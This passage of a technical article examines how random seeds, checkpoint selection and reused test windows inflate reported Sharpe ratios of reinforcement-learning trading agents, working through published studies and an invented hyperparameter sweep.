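| Duong and Huynh, SAC | 5 | 756 | 0.86 | 0.24 | 0.58 | 0.29 |
| Duong and Huynh, PPO-HRAP | 5 | 756 | 0.62 | 0.06 | 0.58 | 0.07 |
| Duong and Huynh, PPO rewarded for profit only | 5 | 756 | 0.34 | 0.01 | 0.58 | 0.01 |
| Yerra and Allam, PPO | 21 | 1,258 | 0.92 | 0.10 | 0.45 | 0.12 |
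| Yerra and Allam, SAC | 7 | 1,258 | 1.06 | 0.14 | 0.45 | 0.17 |

The length of the test explains part of the pattern. Li and colleagues attribute the 4.4-point gap between their best and worst seeds to the seed alone. They changed nothing else, but the gap does not mean that one set of formulas was 4.4 points better than the other. Over 91 days, three unrelated portfolios with equal skill would show a spread at least this large about 17% of the time.

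Another measure in the same paper, the information coefficient, points to luck. It is the correlation between a formula's ranking of stocks and their later returns. For AlphaGen it averaged −0.061 across the three seeds, with a standard deviation of only 0.009, so all three ranked the stocks slightly backwards. The seed with the Sharpe ratio of 1.33 had a coefficient of −0.050. Its forecasts across the whole market were no better than useless, but it made money because the portfolio traded only the top and bottom tenths of the ranking.

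The tests with small spreads have the opposite puzzle. The 21 PPO agents differ by 0.10, although the sampling error of each one's ratio is 0.45. This is possible because agents that own similar stocks share most of their errors. When the agents' returns have a correlation of ρ and their skill is equal, the spread across seeds should be about

(1/√y) · √(1 − ρ)

A spread of 0.10 over five years corresponds to a correlation of about 0.95. The correlation for AlphaGen in Chen and colleagues' test is also about 0.95. Any real differences in skill would widen the spread, so the correlations would have to be even higher to produce the same spread.

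The designs of these tests make such high correlations plausible. Chen and colleagues bought the top fifth of the large companies and sold nothing short, so every seed's portfolio followed the same market. The long-short portfolio in the Agora paper removes most of the market's return, and the remainder can differ completely from one seed to the next. AlphaGen's spread is about 17 times as large in the Agora paper as in the AlphaSAGE paper. The shorter test accounts for a factor of about three. The rest presumably comes from short selling, smaller companies and different ways of combining formulas, though nobody has varied these one at a time. Three seeds give only a rough estimate of a spread, but the small number of seeds is unlikely to explain a gap this wide.

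Yerra and Allam limited their agents to trading 100 shares of each of 30 stocks per day, which makes it hard for an agent trained with any seed to build a position as large as Djomo Goimba's 96%. Even so, agents with similar Sharpe ratios can end with very different amounts of money. The agents' total returns averaged 195%, with a standard deviation of 44 percentage points. At one standard deviation below the average, $10,000 grows to about $25,000, and at one above, to about $34,000.

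In Duong and Huynh's study, the agents whose results varied least across seeds had the least freedom to choose their positions or made the least use of it. A fixed rule based on price trends and market volatility determines 60% of PPO-HRAP's position, so the seed can influence only the other 40%. The results of the PPO agent rewarded for profit alone barely vary because it learned to stay fully invested. With seed 42, they match buy and hold to four decimal places, so the agent's consistency across seeds is not evidence of reliable trading skill.

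Djomo Goimba's agents seem to differ by more than sampling error. Five unrelated portfolios would be expected to show a spread of 0.77, but these all held the same five stocks and had similar maximum drawdowns. If their returns had a correlation of 0.6, sampling error would produce a spread of about 0.49, and a spread as wide as 0.77 would occur only about 5% of the time. Some seeds probably did learn portfolios that suited this period better. Those portfolios may not suit the next period, since an agent that happened to learn to favor one stock does well only as long as that stock does.

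### When the seed changes the comparison

A spread between seeds that is too small to matter in absolute terms can still decide which method looks best. Yerra and Allam's PPO agents averaged a ratio of 0.92, below the 1.03 from buying equal amounts of the 30 stocks and holding them. The best of 21 such agents should have a ratio of about 1.11, so a researcher who reported only the best seed would probably have claimed that PPO beats buy and hold.

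Their SAC results show a milder version of this. SAC's ratio is 1.128 in the abstract, comfortably above buy and hold, but it averages 1.059 over seven seeds. The average's lead over buy and hold is 0.03, smaller than its standard error of 0.05. SAC's advantage over PPO is better supported, with a p-value of 0.027, though Yerra and Allam caution that they may not have tuned the two algorithms equally well.

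The seed can also reverse the apparent effect of an input. Yerra and Allam tested whether news ratings help by replacing them with neutral values. This raised the Sharpe ratio from 0.917 to 0.926 in the one trained agent they examined in detail, but lowered the average across all 21 seeds from 0.920 to 0.907. Neither result is strong evidence because the average difference is not statistically significant, which a study with one seed could not have tested.

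Chen and colleagues used several seeds to check whether their own system, AlphaSAGE, really outperforms AlphaGen and two other rivals. The ranking of the four stayed the same, but the margins shrank:

| System | Sharpe ratio in the main comparison | Average over five seeds |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaSAGE | 1.71 | 1.50 |
| AlphaForge | 0.88 | 0.96 |
| AlphaGen | 0.76 | 0.84 |
| AlphaQCM | 0.36 | 0.52 |

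AlphaSAGE's headline ratio is higher than its five-seed average, while the three rivals in the seed check all have headline ratios below their averages. Using averages cuts AlphaSAGE's lead over AlphaForge from 0.83 to 0.54, which is still several times the spread across seeds. The change matters more for the comparison with genetic programming, an older method that evolves formulas by mutation and recombination and was left out of the seed check. It came second in the main results with 1.55, which is above AlphaSAGE's five-seed average. Chen and colleagues did not report several seeds for genetic programming, so its 1.55 might also be the result of a lucky seed.

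The AlphaSAGE average may also be wrong. All seven figures in that row, from the information coefficient to the Sharpe ratio, are identical to those the paper gives elsewhere for a version of AlphaSAGE with a three-layer network instead of the usual two. This is very unlikely to be a coincidence, so one of the two sets of results is probably a copying error. If the error is in the seed average, the true average is unknown.

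In Duong and Huynh's study, the ranking changes when results are averaged over several seeds. With seed 42, PPO-HRAP had the highest Sharpe ratio, 0.64, while SAC had 0.34, the same as buy and hold. Over five seeds, SAC averaged 0.86 and PPO-HRAP averaged 0.62. Duong and Huynh acknowledge that SAC has better risk-adjusted results across seeds, but they favor PPO-HRAP for its higher average profit, 27% against 20% for SAC.

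The seed cannot fully explain the gap between the single-run and five-seed results. Duong and Huynh list seed 42 among the five, and the single-run SAC agent trained with that seed had a maximum drawdown of 34.1%. If that run were one of the five, their average drawdown would be at least 6.8% even if the other four had no drawdown, but the reported average is 4.7%. Two PPO agents also have single-run results too far from the five-seed average to belong to the sample. Something besides the seed must have changed between the two sets of runs, perhaps the code or the training settings, and the paper does not identify it.

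## When is a seed a trial and when is it a repeat measurement?

A seed is a trial if the researcher may keep the best run and discard the others, because a single lucky run can then determine the result. A seed is a repeat measurement if every run counts equally, either because the researcher averages all the scores or because all the trained agents trade together.

Training more seeds makes their average result more accurate, because lucky and unlucky seeds offset each other, but it makes the best seed's result more misleading.

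Averaging only works if it includes every seed. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, it is not uncommon for published results to cover only the top few of several runs. If five seeds have scores with a standard deviation of 0.5, averaging only the best three raises the expected result by 0.28. Dropping only the worst, perhaps as a failed run, raises it by 0.15. A researcher who keeps adding seeds until the average looks good is also selecting results. Seeds are repeat measurements only if the researcher fixes their number in advance and reports every run.

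### One sweep, four ways to choose

Suppose a researcher trains 30 configurations with five seeds each and saves 20 checkpoints from every run, giving 150 runs and 3,000 policies. The test window lasts two years, and each score is the Sharpe ratio of the agent's excess return over a benchmark with the same market exposure. None of the agents has skill, so the scores centre on zero and differ only by luck.

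The luck has two sources. Scores from runs of the same configuration vary with a standard deviation of 0.5. The configurations themselves differ with a standard deviation of 0.2, because some settings happen to suit these two years. The variance of a single run's score is the sum of the two variances, 0.5² + 0.2² = 0.29, so its standard deviation is √0.29, or about 0.54.

If the researcher scores all 3,000 policies on the test window and publishes the best, the luck threshold is 0.54 × K(3,000) = 0.54 × 3.55, or about 1.91. This is an upper limit because checkpoints from one run are not independent. *VST* (2026), a paper on a search for trading strategies by cooperating software agents, also describes its threshold for 852 correlated portfolios as an upper limit.

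If the selection is only among the final policies of each run, there are 150 candidates, and the threshold is 0.54 × K(150) = 0.54 × 2.67 ≈ 1.44. This is slightly too high because the results of the five runs of each configuration are correlated.

If the researcher averages the five final scores of each configuration and picks the highest average, there are 30 candidates. Averaging divides the seed variance by five but does not change the configuration variance, so the variance of each average is 0.5²/5 + 0.2² = 0.09. The standard deviation is 0.30, and the threshold is 0.30 × K(30) = 0.30 × 2.07, or about 0.62.

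The researcher can also make every choice on the validation window and score only the winner on the test window. This inflates the validation score by up to 1.91 if all 3,000 policies are compared there. The test score needs no deflation because it was not used to select the winner.

| What the researcher selects | Candidates on the test window | Standard deviation of scores | K(N) | Luck threshold |
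|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best of all checkpoints | 3,000 | 0.54 | 3.55 | at most 1.91 |
| Best final policy | 150 | 0.54 | 2.67 | 1.44 |
| Best configuration by seed average | 30 | 0.30 | 2.07 | 0.62 |
| Winner on validation, tested once | 1 | – | – | none |

A published Sharpe ratio of 1.5 would mean something different in each row. As the best of 3,000 policies, it is below the maximum expected from luck alone, and the DSR is 0.28. As the best of 150 final policies, it roughly equals the maximum expected from luck. As a five-seed average, it is more than twice the corresponding threshold. For an agent tested once, the ratio has a standard error of 0.71 over two years, so 1.5 is 2.1 standard errors above zero, which gives 98% confidence that the true ratio is positive.

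The count and the variance must describe the same candidates. Going from 150 runs to 30 averages lowers K by 22% but the standard deviation by 44%. A researcher who enters 30 trials with the standard deviation of single runs gets a threshold of 1.12, nearly twice the correct 0.62. The count alone often matters less. *Verify Claims, Not Scores* counted all five seeds of each configuration, which raises K by only about 11%, from 3.55 to 3.95.

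Some procedures mix the two uses of a seed. A researcher might choose the configuration with the best average, then publish that configuration's best run. The average should be about 0.62 by luck alone, and taking the best of five seeds adds 0.5 × K(5) = 0.60, so the published ratio should be about 1.22. The researcher could truthfully report choosing the configuration by its average over five seeds, but a reader who compared the published ratio with 0.62 would be badly misled.

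Averaging over seeds also tends to select better configurations. Suppose the differences between configurations are real skill and only the differences between seeds are luck. Skill then accounts for 0.04/0.29, or 14%, of the variance in single-run scores. The best of 150 runs has an expected score of 1.44, so its configuration should have a true advantage of about 0.14 × 1.44 = 0.20. For five-seed averages, skill accounts for 0.04/0.09, or 44%, of the variance. The best average has a lower expected score, 0.62, but its configuration has a larger expected advantage, 0.44 × 0.62 = 0.28. Choosing with perfect knowledge of every configuration would give 0.41.

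This comparison assumes that a good seed's advantage is luck and will not last. If some seeds led to better trading rules, keeping the best run would preserve part of that advantage. The run would still count as a trial, because we can't tell from its score on one test window how much of its lead is skill.

### The case for keeping reruns separate

*Evaluating LLM Trading Agents* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) treats reruns as a different kind of evidence from trials. The review, the source of the earlier example with 12 configurations, covers 18 papers on language-model agents. To meet its standard for selection and reruns, a paper must protect its result against selection and report at least three complete runs with their spread. None of the 16 papers to which the standard applied met it in full, and the reviewers found no DSR calculation in any of them.

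One of those papers describes FinMem, an agent with a layered memory. Its developers chose the risk setting with the highest cumulative return in the test period. They also reported five repeated trials and a significance test, but Xu and colleagues point out that the repeats do not correct for that choice. A rerun keeps the configuration fixed and varies the randomness, so it shows how much results vary on one market history, not how many alternatives the researcher tried.

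The review therefore keeps rerun records separate from the inputs to the DSR and the probability of backtest overfitting (PBO). The PBO estimates how often the best candidate on one part of the data falls below the median on the rest. It is calculated from a table of returns with one column per configuration, so the researcher has to decide how to combine reruns before filling in the table.

One practical reason for this separation is that counting every rerun as a trial would penalize careful researchers. With one seed for each of the 30 configurations, the threshold in the invented sweep is 1.12. With 20 seeds each, treating all 600 runs as trials would raise it to 1.67, even if the researcher averaged all 20 results for each configuration. The correct threshold for those averages is about 0.47, so the extra runs make the result easier to defend.

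The two views agree on more than they seem to. Xu and colleagues accept the counting rule used here, that choosing the best individual seed creates a larger set of candidates. Both views also imply that the 30 configurations still compete with one another after five reruns are averaged. The separation is right only when the researcher averages the reruns instead of choosing among them.

The kind of agent accounts for the remaining difference. A language-model agent usually draws new random numbers for each decision, so its best rerun is a sequence of trades that nobody can reliably repeat. Reporting that rerun would be misleading, but there is often nothing to deploy. A reinforcement-learning run produces a trained network that the researcher can save and reuse, so picking the best seed is natural. A paper that publishes one agent therefore needs to state how that agent's seed was chosen.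 If it doesn't, the cautious assumption is that the researcher compared several seeds and kept the best.

### Averaging scores or trading together

The average Sharpe ratio across five seeds is a fair description of a method, and it estimates how well one new run of the same configuration would do on the same market history. A researcher who plans to deploy a single agent can use the average as a forecast if they choose the agent without using the scores.

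An ensemble is a different product. The five agents trade one account, for example by averaging their portfolio weights every day, and the account has its own return series and Sharpe ratio. Its mean return before costs is the average of the five agents' mean returns, but its volatility is lower because the agents' gains and losses partly cancel. If the n agents have equal volatility and every pair of return series has a correlation of ρ, then

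ensemble ratio = average ratio / √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

In the invented sweep, the sampling error of one run over two years is 0.71 and the spread between seeds is 0.5, which implies a correlation of about 0.5. The denominator for five agents is then √0.6, or 0.77, so an ensemble of five agents with an average ratio of 0.8 would have a ratio of about 1.03. Trading costs could widen the gap between the ensemble and the average agent, since one agent's purchase can cancel another's sale before either reaches the market.

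Diversification magnifies lucky results by the same factor as real ones, so the better ratio does not mean that the ensemble has more skill. If a researcher compares the 30 configurations as ensembles, their ratios vary more than the seed averages do, and the luck threshold rises from 0.62 to about 0.80. A researcher who publishes an ensemble's ratio must therefore calculate the threshold from the ratios of the other ensembles, not from seed averages.

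Averaging or otherwise combining all five seeds in an ensemble adds no trials beyond the 30 configurations, but choosing which seeds to include does, because five agents can form 31 different ensembles, counting single agents. With 30 configurations, that makes 930 candidates, though many would share most of their members. Publishing whichever did better, the full ensemble or its best member, is also selection.

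### How many seeds does a comparison need?

Five seeds make an average more reliable, but they rarely show which of two configurations is better. Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, a book about training language models, gives the standard formula for the number of seeds each configuration needs:

n ≈ 2σ²(z_α + z_β)² / Δ²

Δ is the true difference the researcher wants to detect, and σ is the standard deviation across seeds. For a two-sided test at the 5% level, z_α is 1.96. For 80% power (an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists), z_β is 0.84. The formula follows from requiring Δ to be 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.8 times the standard error of the difference between two averages of n seeds, which is σ√(2/n).

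Detecting a Sharpe difference of 0.3 takes about 85 seeds per configuration (2 × 0.49 × 7.84 / 0.09) when the seed standard deviation is 0.7, a little below the spread among Djomo Goimba's PPO agents. Detecting half that difference takes four times as many seeds. With five seeds per configuration, the test has 80% power only for differences of about 1.4 or more, which is larger than most of the improvements that trading papers claim.

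The invented sweep has the same problem. If the true skill of its configurations has a standard deviation of 0.2, two of them typically differ by about 0.28. Detecting that difference with a seed standard deviation of 0.5 takes about 49 seeds each, or 1,470 runs for the whole sweep instead of 150. The winner by seed average is a reasonable choice, but 150 runs are too few to show that it beats the runner-up.

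Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018) showed in *How Many Random Seeds?* how easily small samples mislead. They compared two sets of five runs of the same algorithm on a simulated running robot and found a significant difference, with a p-value of 0.031. A 5% test should produce a false positive like this one time in 20, but in their experiments, confidence intervals made by resampling five seeds produced one about 10% of the time.

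Researchers also have to estimate σ before they can use the formula, and a small pilot study tends to underestimate it. Colas and colleagues give an example in which 17 seeds are needed, but an unluckily low estimate from five pilot runs gives seven. They recommend at least 20 pilot runs, which is more than most trading studies train in total.

*GoAnt* (2026), a study of automated searches for trading signals, is unusually open about this limit. It reports averages over five seeds and treats any narrow difference as unresolved. It resamples whole seeds rather than individual signals, because signals from the same run are not independent evidence about the method. But it has only five values to resample, so Colas and colleagues' results suggest that its confidence intervals are too narrow. *GoAnt* also treats methods as independent samples when comparing them, even if they use the same seed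 numbers. A shared seed starts both searches with the same random numbers, but the runs have little in common after their first different decision.

Reducing σ can take less compute than adding seeds. Verma found that a training set-up with a third of the standard deviation needed about a ninth as many runs. Position limits might have a similar effect for trading agents. Yerra and Allam's PPO agents, whose daily trades were limited in size, had a spread of 0.10. At that spread, a handful of seeds would be enough to detect a difference of 0.3.

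### Why more seeds do not replace more market history

Even 85 seeds per configuration would show only which configuration does better on average over the same test window. All the runs use the same prices, so they share any luck specific to that period. Verma similarly separates the spread between language-model training runs from the error due to a limited set of test questions. Trading researchers can't create more historical data the way language-model researchers can often write more questions.

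If all seeds have equal skill, the standard error of their average Sharpe ratio is

√( (1/y) · (ρ + (1 − ρ)/n) )

where y is the length of the test in years. The part with n shrinks as the number of seeds grows, and the part with ρ alone does not. With the invented sweep's two-year window and correlation of 0.5, the error falls quickly at first and then stops:

| Seeds averaged | Standard error of the average ratio |
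|---|---|
| 1 | 0.71 |
| 5 | 0.55 |
| 20 | 0.51 |
| Unlimited | 0.50 |

Five seeds achieve most of the possible reduction. With more seeds, the researcher measures more precisely how the configuration did in these two years. If the seeds also differ in skill, the limit is above 0.50.

A precise average can therefore be almost worthless as a forecast. In *Trained, Frozen, or Absent*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) re-examined their earlier preprint on ranking Japanese stocks with a neural network that included a small simulated quantum circuit. The preprint had reported a Sharpe ratio of 0.538 ± 0.042 over 22 trading days. An annual ratio estimated from 22 days has a sampling error of about 3.4, some 80 times the stated uncertainty. When they rescored the work over 241 days, the result was no longer significant.

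Their new study, which does not use reinforcement learning, also shows that a short history can be enough to compare two models precisely. Over 500 days with five seeds, networks with a trained circuit and networks with a frozen, untrained one had Sharpe ratios within 0.03 of each other, although the error of either ratio alone is about 0.71. The difference can be measured this precisely when the two portfolios are nearly the same, because random market movements affect both almost equally and cancel out. The result held in a later, profitable period and on US stocks, where every version lost money. It was still unclear whether any version could make money, since the highest DSR was 0.17.

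Simulated markets are an exception. In *Verify Claims, Not Scores*, each seed generates a new price history as well as new random choices by the agent, so adding seeds reduces the error from both sources. But the results describe the simulator, and its developer does not present them as evidence about real markets.

In the Turku master's thesis *AI-Driven Portfolio Management*, Aarnio (2025) examined both errors for agents that divide money among ten large US stocks. He trained PPO, DDPG and A2C (advantage actor-critic, a simpler relative of PPO) on data from 2010 to 2019. He compared a grid of 32 configurations on a validation year and retrained the best one for each algorithm. The test ran from 2020 to 2024, about 1,250 trading days. The benchmark held equal amounts of all ten stocks.

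| Strategy | Sharpe ratio | Gap to equal weights | p-value of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 1.075 | – | – |
| DDPG | 0.916 | 0.159 | 0.474 |
| A2C | 0.840 | 0.235 | 0.467 |
| PPO | 0.805 | 0.270 | 0.501 |

The p-values come from a block bootstrap. Aarnio cut the test period into 21-day blocks, drew blocks at random to build 1,000 artificial histories, and calculated how often a gap at least as large as the observed one would appear if the agent and the benchmark were equally good. Drawing whole blocks preserves short-term patterns in the returns. This method measures the error from the limited market history, but it keeps the trained agents fixed, so it doesn't measure how much results vary between seeds.

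To check the effect of the seed, Aarnio trained each algorithm again with several seeds and reported the median result. These runs are repeat measurements because reporting the median does not select the best seed. The medians showed no lasting advantage over equal weights either. But the repeat runs used 10,000 to 50,000 training steps instead of 200,000 to 500,000, so they do not show how much the results of the agents in the table would vary with the seed.

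Aarnio acknowledges that the test has limited power. His figures imply that it could easily have missed a moderate difference, although he suggests that it would probably have detected one. If the differences are roughly normally distributed, the p-values correspond to standard errors of about 0.22 for DDPG, 0.32 for A2C and 0.40 for PPO. For an 80% chance of detection, the true difference must be 2.8 times the standard error, or between 0.6 and 1.1. The thesis therefore gives no evidence that the agents beat equal weights, but it cannot show that they are equally good. Detecting a difference of 0.3 with the same power would take roughly 20 to 70 years of daily returns, however many seeds he trained.

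## Does choosing the best checkpoint add trials?

Choosing the best checkpoint adds trials only to the window used to make the choice, usually the validation window. If researchers instead evaluate every checkpoint on the test window and report the best, a single run can add dozens of test trials.

### Three rules for keeping a checkpoint

The simplest rule is to train for a fixed number of episodes and keep the last checkpoint. The choice doesn't depend on scores, so luck cannot influence it. But if a researcher compared several training lengths and chose the one with the best results, the last checkpoint was also selected by its score.

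A more common rule is to finish the run, score every saved checkpoint on the validation window and keep the one with the highest score. Under the third rule, the researcher also uses the validation scores to decide when to end training. As Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026) define it in *Don't stop me now*, training with a patience of T stops after T checks in a row without a score higher than the best so far, and the researcher keeps the checkpoint that first reached that best score. Neagu and colleagues used this rule with a patience of ten.

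Both validation rules pick the checkpoint with the highest validation score, and those scores are noisy. Suppose an agent has learned all it can by the first check, so its true Sharpe ratio stays flat afterward. Its validation score still changes because each update alters a few trades and some of them happen to make money in the validation window, so the luckiest checkpoint gets the highest score.

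If the luck of 40 such checkpoints is independent, the best should score K(40) = 2.19 standard deviations above their average. Stopping early reduces this by less than a fifth. The kth of a series of independent scores sets a new record with probability 1/k, so records soon become rare, and a patience of ten ends training after about 19 checks on average. This saves about half the computation, but the kept checkpoint still scores about 1.8 standard deviations above the average.

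### From zero to 2.19 standard deviations

Real checkpoints from one run are much more alike than independent trials. If all 40 make the same trades, their scores are identical and choosing among them adds no inflation. The inflation therefore lies between zero and 2.19 standard deviations of the checkpoints' scores on the window used to choose.

That spread shrinks as the checkpoints become more similar. Over two years, the sampling error of one Sharpe ratio is 0.71. If all the checkpoints are equally skilled and the returns of every pair have a correlation of 0.9, the spread of their scores is 0.71 × √0.1, or 0.22, and the best looks about 0.49 better than the average. At a correlation of 0.99, it looks about 0.15 better. Even 0.15 is as large as some improvements that trading papers report.

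A researcher who deflates a validation score can also set the luck threshold too low by using only the best checkpoint from each run. Suppose a sweep has 180 configurations with 40 checkpoints each, no agent has any skill, and single scores have a standard deviation of 1. If the checkpoints are independent, the 180 best scores are centered on about 2.2, not zero, with a standard deviation of about 0.48. A researcher who calculates the luck threshold from 180 trials and this smaller standard deviation gets 0.48 × 2.73 = 1.31, but the best of all 7,200 checkpoints should score about 3.78.

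Measuring the spread at the same fixed point in every run, such as the last checkpoint, avoids this error. The standard deviation is then 1, and the threshold lies between 2.73 (counting only runs as trials) and 3.78 (counting every checkpoint).

### When the rule is part of the strategy

Choosing the best checkpoint on validation data doesn't add trials to a later test if the researcher fixed the selection rule beforehand. The test then evaluates the whole procedure of training, scoring the checkpoints on validation data, keeping one and trading with it. Only one agent reaches the test, however many checkpoints the researcher scored.

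The same reasoning covers strategies that repeat the choice many times. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Automated Stock Trading* (2025) describes one that retrains three agents (PPO, A2C and DDPG) every three months. It scores them on a three-month validation window, and the agent with the highest Sharpe ratio trades for the next quarter. Ten years of this would involve 40 selections but count as one trial, because each winner is fixed before its quarter begins and the quarters form a single series of test returns.

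The rule for choosing a checkpoint can add trials, though, if it is chosen by test performance. A researcher who tests both the last checkpoint and the best validation checkpoint, then publishes the better result, has chosen between two candidates on the test window. Trying several values of early-stopping patience and keeping the one with the best test result has the same effect.

Jia, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *EvoNash-MARL*, used a more elaborate rule for a system that decides how much to invest in US stocks and funds. The system maintains a population of 16 trading policies, reweights and mutates them in rounds, and scores its checkpoints by

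S = excess Sharpe − λ₁·|min(0, excess CVaR)| − λ₂·|min(0, worst excess day)| − λ₃·violation

Excess returns are measured against SPY, a fund that tracks the S&P 500. CVaR is the average return on the worst days, and the violation term measures how far tail losses exceed preset limits. The λs are fixed weights. If λ₃ is very large, the rule ranks checkpoints first by how little they break the limits and then by performance, so it can reject a profitable checkpoint with large tail losses. The rule still takes the maximum of noisy scores, and the worst day in a short window is also a noisy measure.

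In each of 120 windows, the team trained on 252 days, used the last fifth of them for validation, and froze the chosen checkpoint before testing it on the next 21 days. Choosing the checkpoint this way therefore adds no trials to the 2,520 test days. It may not improve the agent much either, because a Sharpe ratio measured over about 50 validation days has a sampling error of about 2.2.

The system's versions are a different matter, because Jia and colleagues ranked them on the test windows themselves:

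| Version | Mean excess Sharpe ratio over 120 windows | Robust score |
|---|---|---|
| v21 | 0.760 | −0.020 |
| v17 | 0.735 | −0.046 |
| v20b | 0.721 | −0.061 |

The robust score is the mean minus penalties for variation between windows and for the worst window. Version v21, the paper's final system, earned only about 0.06 percentage points more per year than v17. Two tests that allow for the number of versions compared, White's Reality Check and a simplified test of superior predictive ability, gave p-values of 0.68 and 0.50. The published statistics match the lead over v17, so they test whether any later version improved on v17, not whether the system beat the market.

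Against SPY, v21 had an excess Sharpe ratio of 0.54 over ten years, or 1.7 standard errors above zero before any correction for selection. The listed versions are so similar that choosing among them could have added very little to that ratio. Even choosing among 21 versions with the same small spread would add only about 0.04. But the numbering suggests that the team built versions whose results the paper does not report, and those may have differed more. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot rule out selection bias.

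### A sound checkpoint rule with a reused test window

A student project at Stanford University handled seeds and checkpoints correctly but still let the test window shape the result. The student used PPO to train a small neural network that scores every S&P 500 stock each quarter from about 25 measures, including value, profitability, growth, recent returns and earnings surprises. The agent holds equal amounts of the 60 stocks with the highest scores. The reward is the quarter's return minus a penalty for turnover. The stock lists include companies that later left the index, so the backtest avoids survivorship bias.

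The agent trained on data from 1998 to 2015. In each run, the student kept the checkpoint with the best Sharpe ratio over 2016–2019 and tested it on 2020–2024. The five seeds had test Sharpe ratios of 1.38, 1.23, 1.22, 1.40 and 0.73.

| Strategy, 2020–2024 | Sharpe ratio | Total return | Maximum drawdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, average of five seeds | 1.19 | 134% | −19.9% |
| S&P 500, equal weights | 0.81 | 102% | −23.0% |
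| S&P 500, weighted by company size | 1.11 | 128% | −23.8% |

The five seeds are repeat measurements, and the checkpoints add no trials to the test because they were chosen on validation data. The student is also cautious, claiming only to match the size-weighted index.

Choosing the checkpoint by its validation score did no harm but probably did little good. In a run that the student presents as representative, the training reward rose and leveled off, while the validation Sharpe ratio oscillated without steady improvement. A Sharpe ratio estimated from four years of data has a sampling error of 0.5, and the agent makes only 16 decisions in that time. The checkpoint with the highest validation ratio may therefore be hardly better than any other.

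The test window may also have influenced the design. An earlier version of the agent, built to maximize returns, had test ratios from −0.32 to 0.86 depending on the seed. The student concluded that this version did not reliably beat the market and redesigned the agent to hold equal amounts of a fixed number of stocks. The report compares the two versions as if both were tested on the same window. If they were, the redesign was a response to test results, and the new agent was at least the second candidate on that window.

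The choice of 60 stocks raises the same problem. Smaller portfolios did better in validation and larger ones did better in the test, so a researcher who chose the size from validation results would have reported a smaller portfolio, probably with a lower test ratio. The student describes 60 as the most stable of the large portfolios examined, and the published evidence for this is the spread of test results across seeds. The student does not report how many sizes they tried.

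The student explicitly used test results to decide how to weight the stocks, keeping equal weights because putting more money into the highest-scoring stocks did not improve the test Sharpe ratio and tended to raise turnover. The student also tried adding industry labels to the inputs, which did slightly worse, and the main result comes from the version without them.

Even a few such choices matter when the lead is small. The five ratios have a sample standard deviation of 0.27, so their average has a standard error of about 0.12 from the seeds alone. If two designs are equally good and each has five seeds, picking the one with the higher average adds about 0.56 × 0.12 = 0.07 to the expected result, which is close to the agent's 0.08 lead over the size-weighted index. Its 0.38 lead over the equal-weight index is harder to explain this way, although both comparisons rest on the same five years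 of prices.

The project warns against choosing models on the test set, because the spread between seeds was often larger than the effect of changing a setting. It describes its comparisons of settings as diagnostic, which is reasonable for most of them, but the size and weighting of the portfolio went into the main result.

### Is the best checkpoint better than the last?

A rule for choosing checkpoints that adds no test trials may still be no better than keeping the last checkpoint, and trading papers rarely check whether it is. Wang and Klabjan (2023) checked this in *An Ensemble Method of Deep Reinforcement Learning for Automated Cryptocurrency Trading*, using PPO agents that traded five coins hourly without trading costs. They retrained the agent every month on the previous six months of prices and tested it on the next month, for four years.

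Within each training period, they drew nine separate weeks at random as validation sets. For each week, they kept the checkpoint with the best return, averaged over several successive checks so that a single spike could not determine the choice. They also combined the nine checkpoints into one policy, which draws its trade from a mixture of the nine at every step.

| Agent | Sharpe ratio | Maximum drawdown |
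|---|---|---|
| Last checkpoint | 0.89 | 80% |
| Average of the individual validation choices | 0.97 | 77% |
| The validation choices combined | 1.07 | 70% |
| Buy and hold | 0.81 | 74% |

The validation choices beat the last checkpoint by 0.08 on average, but their own results had a standard deviation of 0.07, so the last checkpoint's result would not be unusual among them. The results are consistent with either a small benefit from selection or none. The combined policy's further gain is about what diversification would produce if the nine agents' returns had a correlation of 0.8.

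The comparison is also weak because the validation weeks lie inside the training period, so a checkpoint could score well on them by fitting prices it had already trained on. Wang and Klabjan argue that this matters less in reinforcement learning, because the agent reaches the same week with different holdings and cash. But the prices are still the same, and a separate validation window would be a fairer test of the rule.

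*Multi-Objective reward generalization* (2022), a study of agents that trade a single asset, kept track of the best model found so far during training. The model's test performance was only "loosely correlated" with its score on the evaluation data, which the paper attributes to noisy training and to differences between the evaluation and test periods.

Larger experiments outside trading measure how much of a checkpoint's apparent lead carries over to new data, though they are not evidence about markets. Chang, Zhang and Wu (2026), in *From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning*, studied language models trained on worked examples, mostly in mathematics. In 75 runs with 10 to 31 checkpoints each, they split the test questions in half, chose the checkpoint that was most accurate on one half, and compared it with the last checkpoint on both halves.

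The chosen checkpoint led by 1.33 percentage points on the half used to choose it but by only 0.05 on the other half, so almost all of the apparent gain was luck. In a related comparison of 81 runs, checkpoints chosen by accuracy on separate validation questions scored 0.01 points below the last checkpoint (95% interval −0.27 to 0.24). Choosing by validation loss, a measure of how much probability the model assigns to the reference answers, did worse than keeping the last checkpoint.

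In 60 of the mathematics runs, increasing the validation set from 32 examples to about 310 improved the chosen checkpoint's accuracy by 0.32 points, although the chosen checkpoint still did not clearly beat the last one. Adding validation data is harder for a trading researcher, because a longer validation window takes data away from training or testing, or reaches back to older market conditions.

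Apicella and colleagues studied early stopping in classification tasks by measuring how far each chosen checkpoint fell short of the best test score in the full run. For small networks trained with a standard loss on 26 datasets, they chose and judged checkpoints by macro-F1, a score that weights every class equally. When training ran for the full 20,000 passes through the data, 5% of runs fell short by more than 17%. When training stopped after 20 passes without improvement, 5% of runs fell short by more than 43%. On two image datasets with the same training loss, the two rules did equally well, with 5% of runs falling short by more than 2%.

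Some of the shortfall is unavoidable, because the best test score in a run is partly lucky. But both rules are compared with that same score, so the larger shortfall on the 26 datasets comes from stopping early. A few bad scores in a row ended training before better checkpoints appeared. Trading agents could have the same problem, since their validation scores are very noisy, but the right patience setting for them can't be inferred from what works for a classifier.

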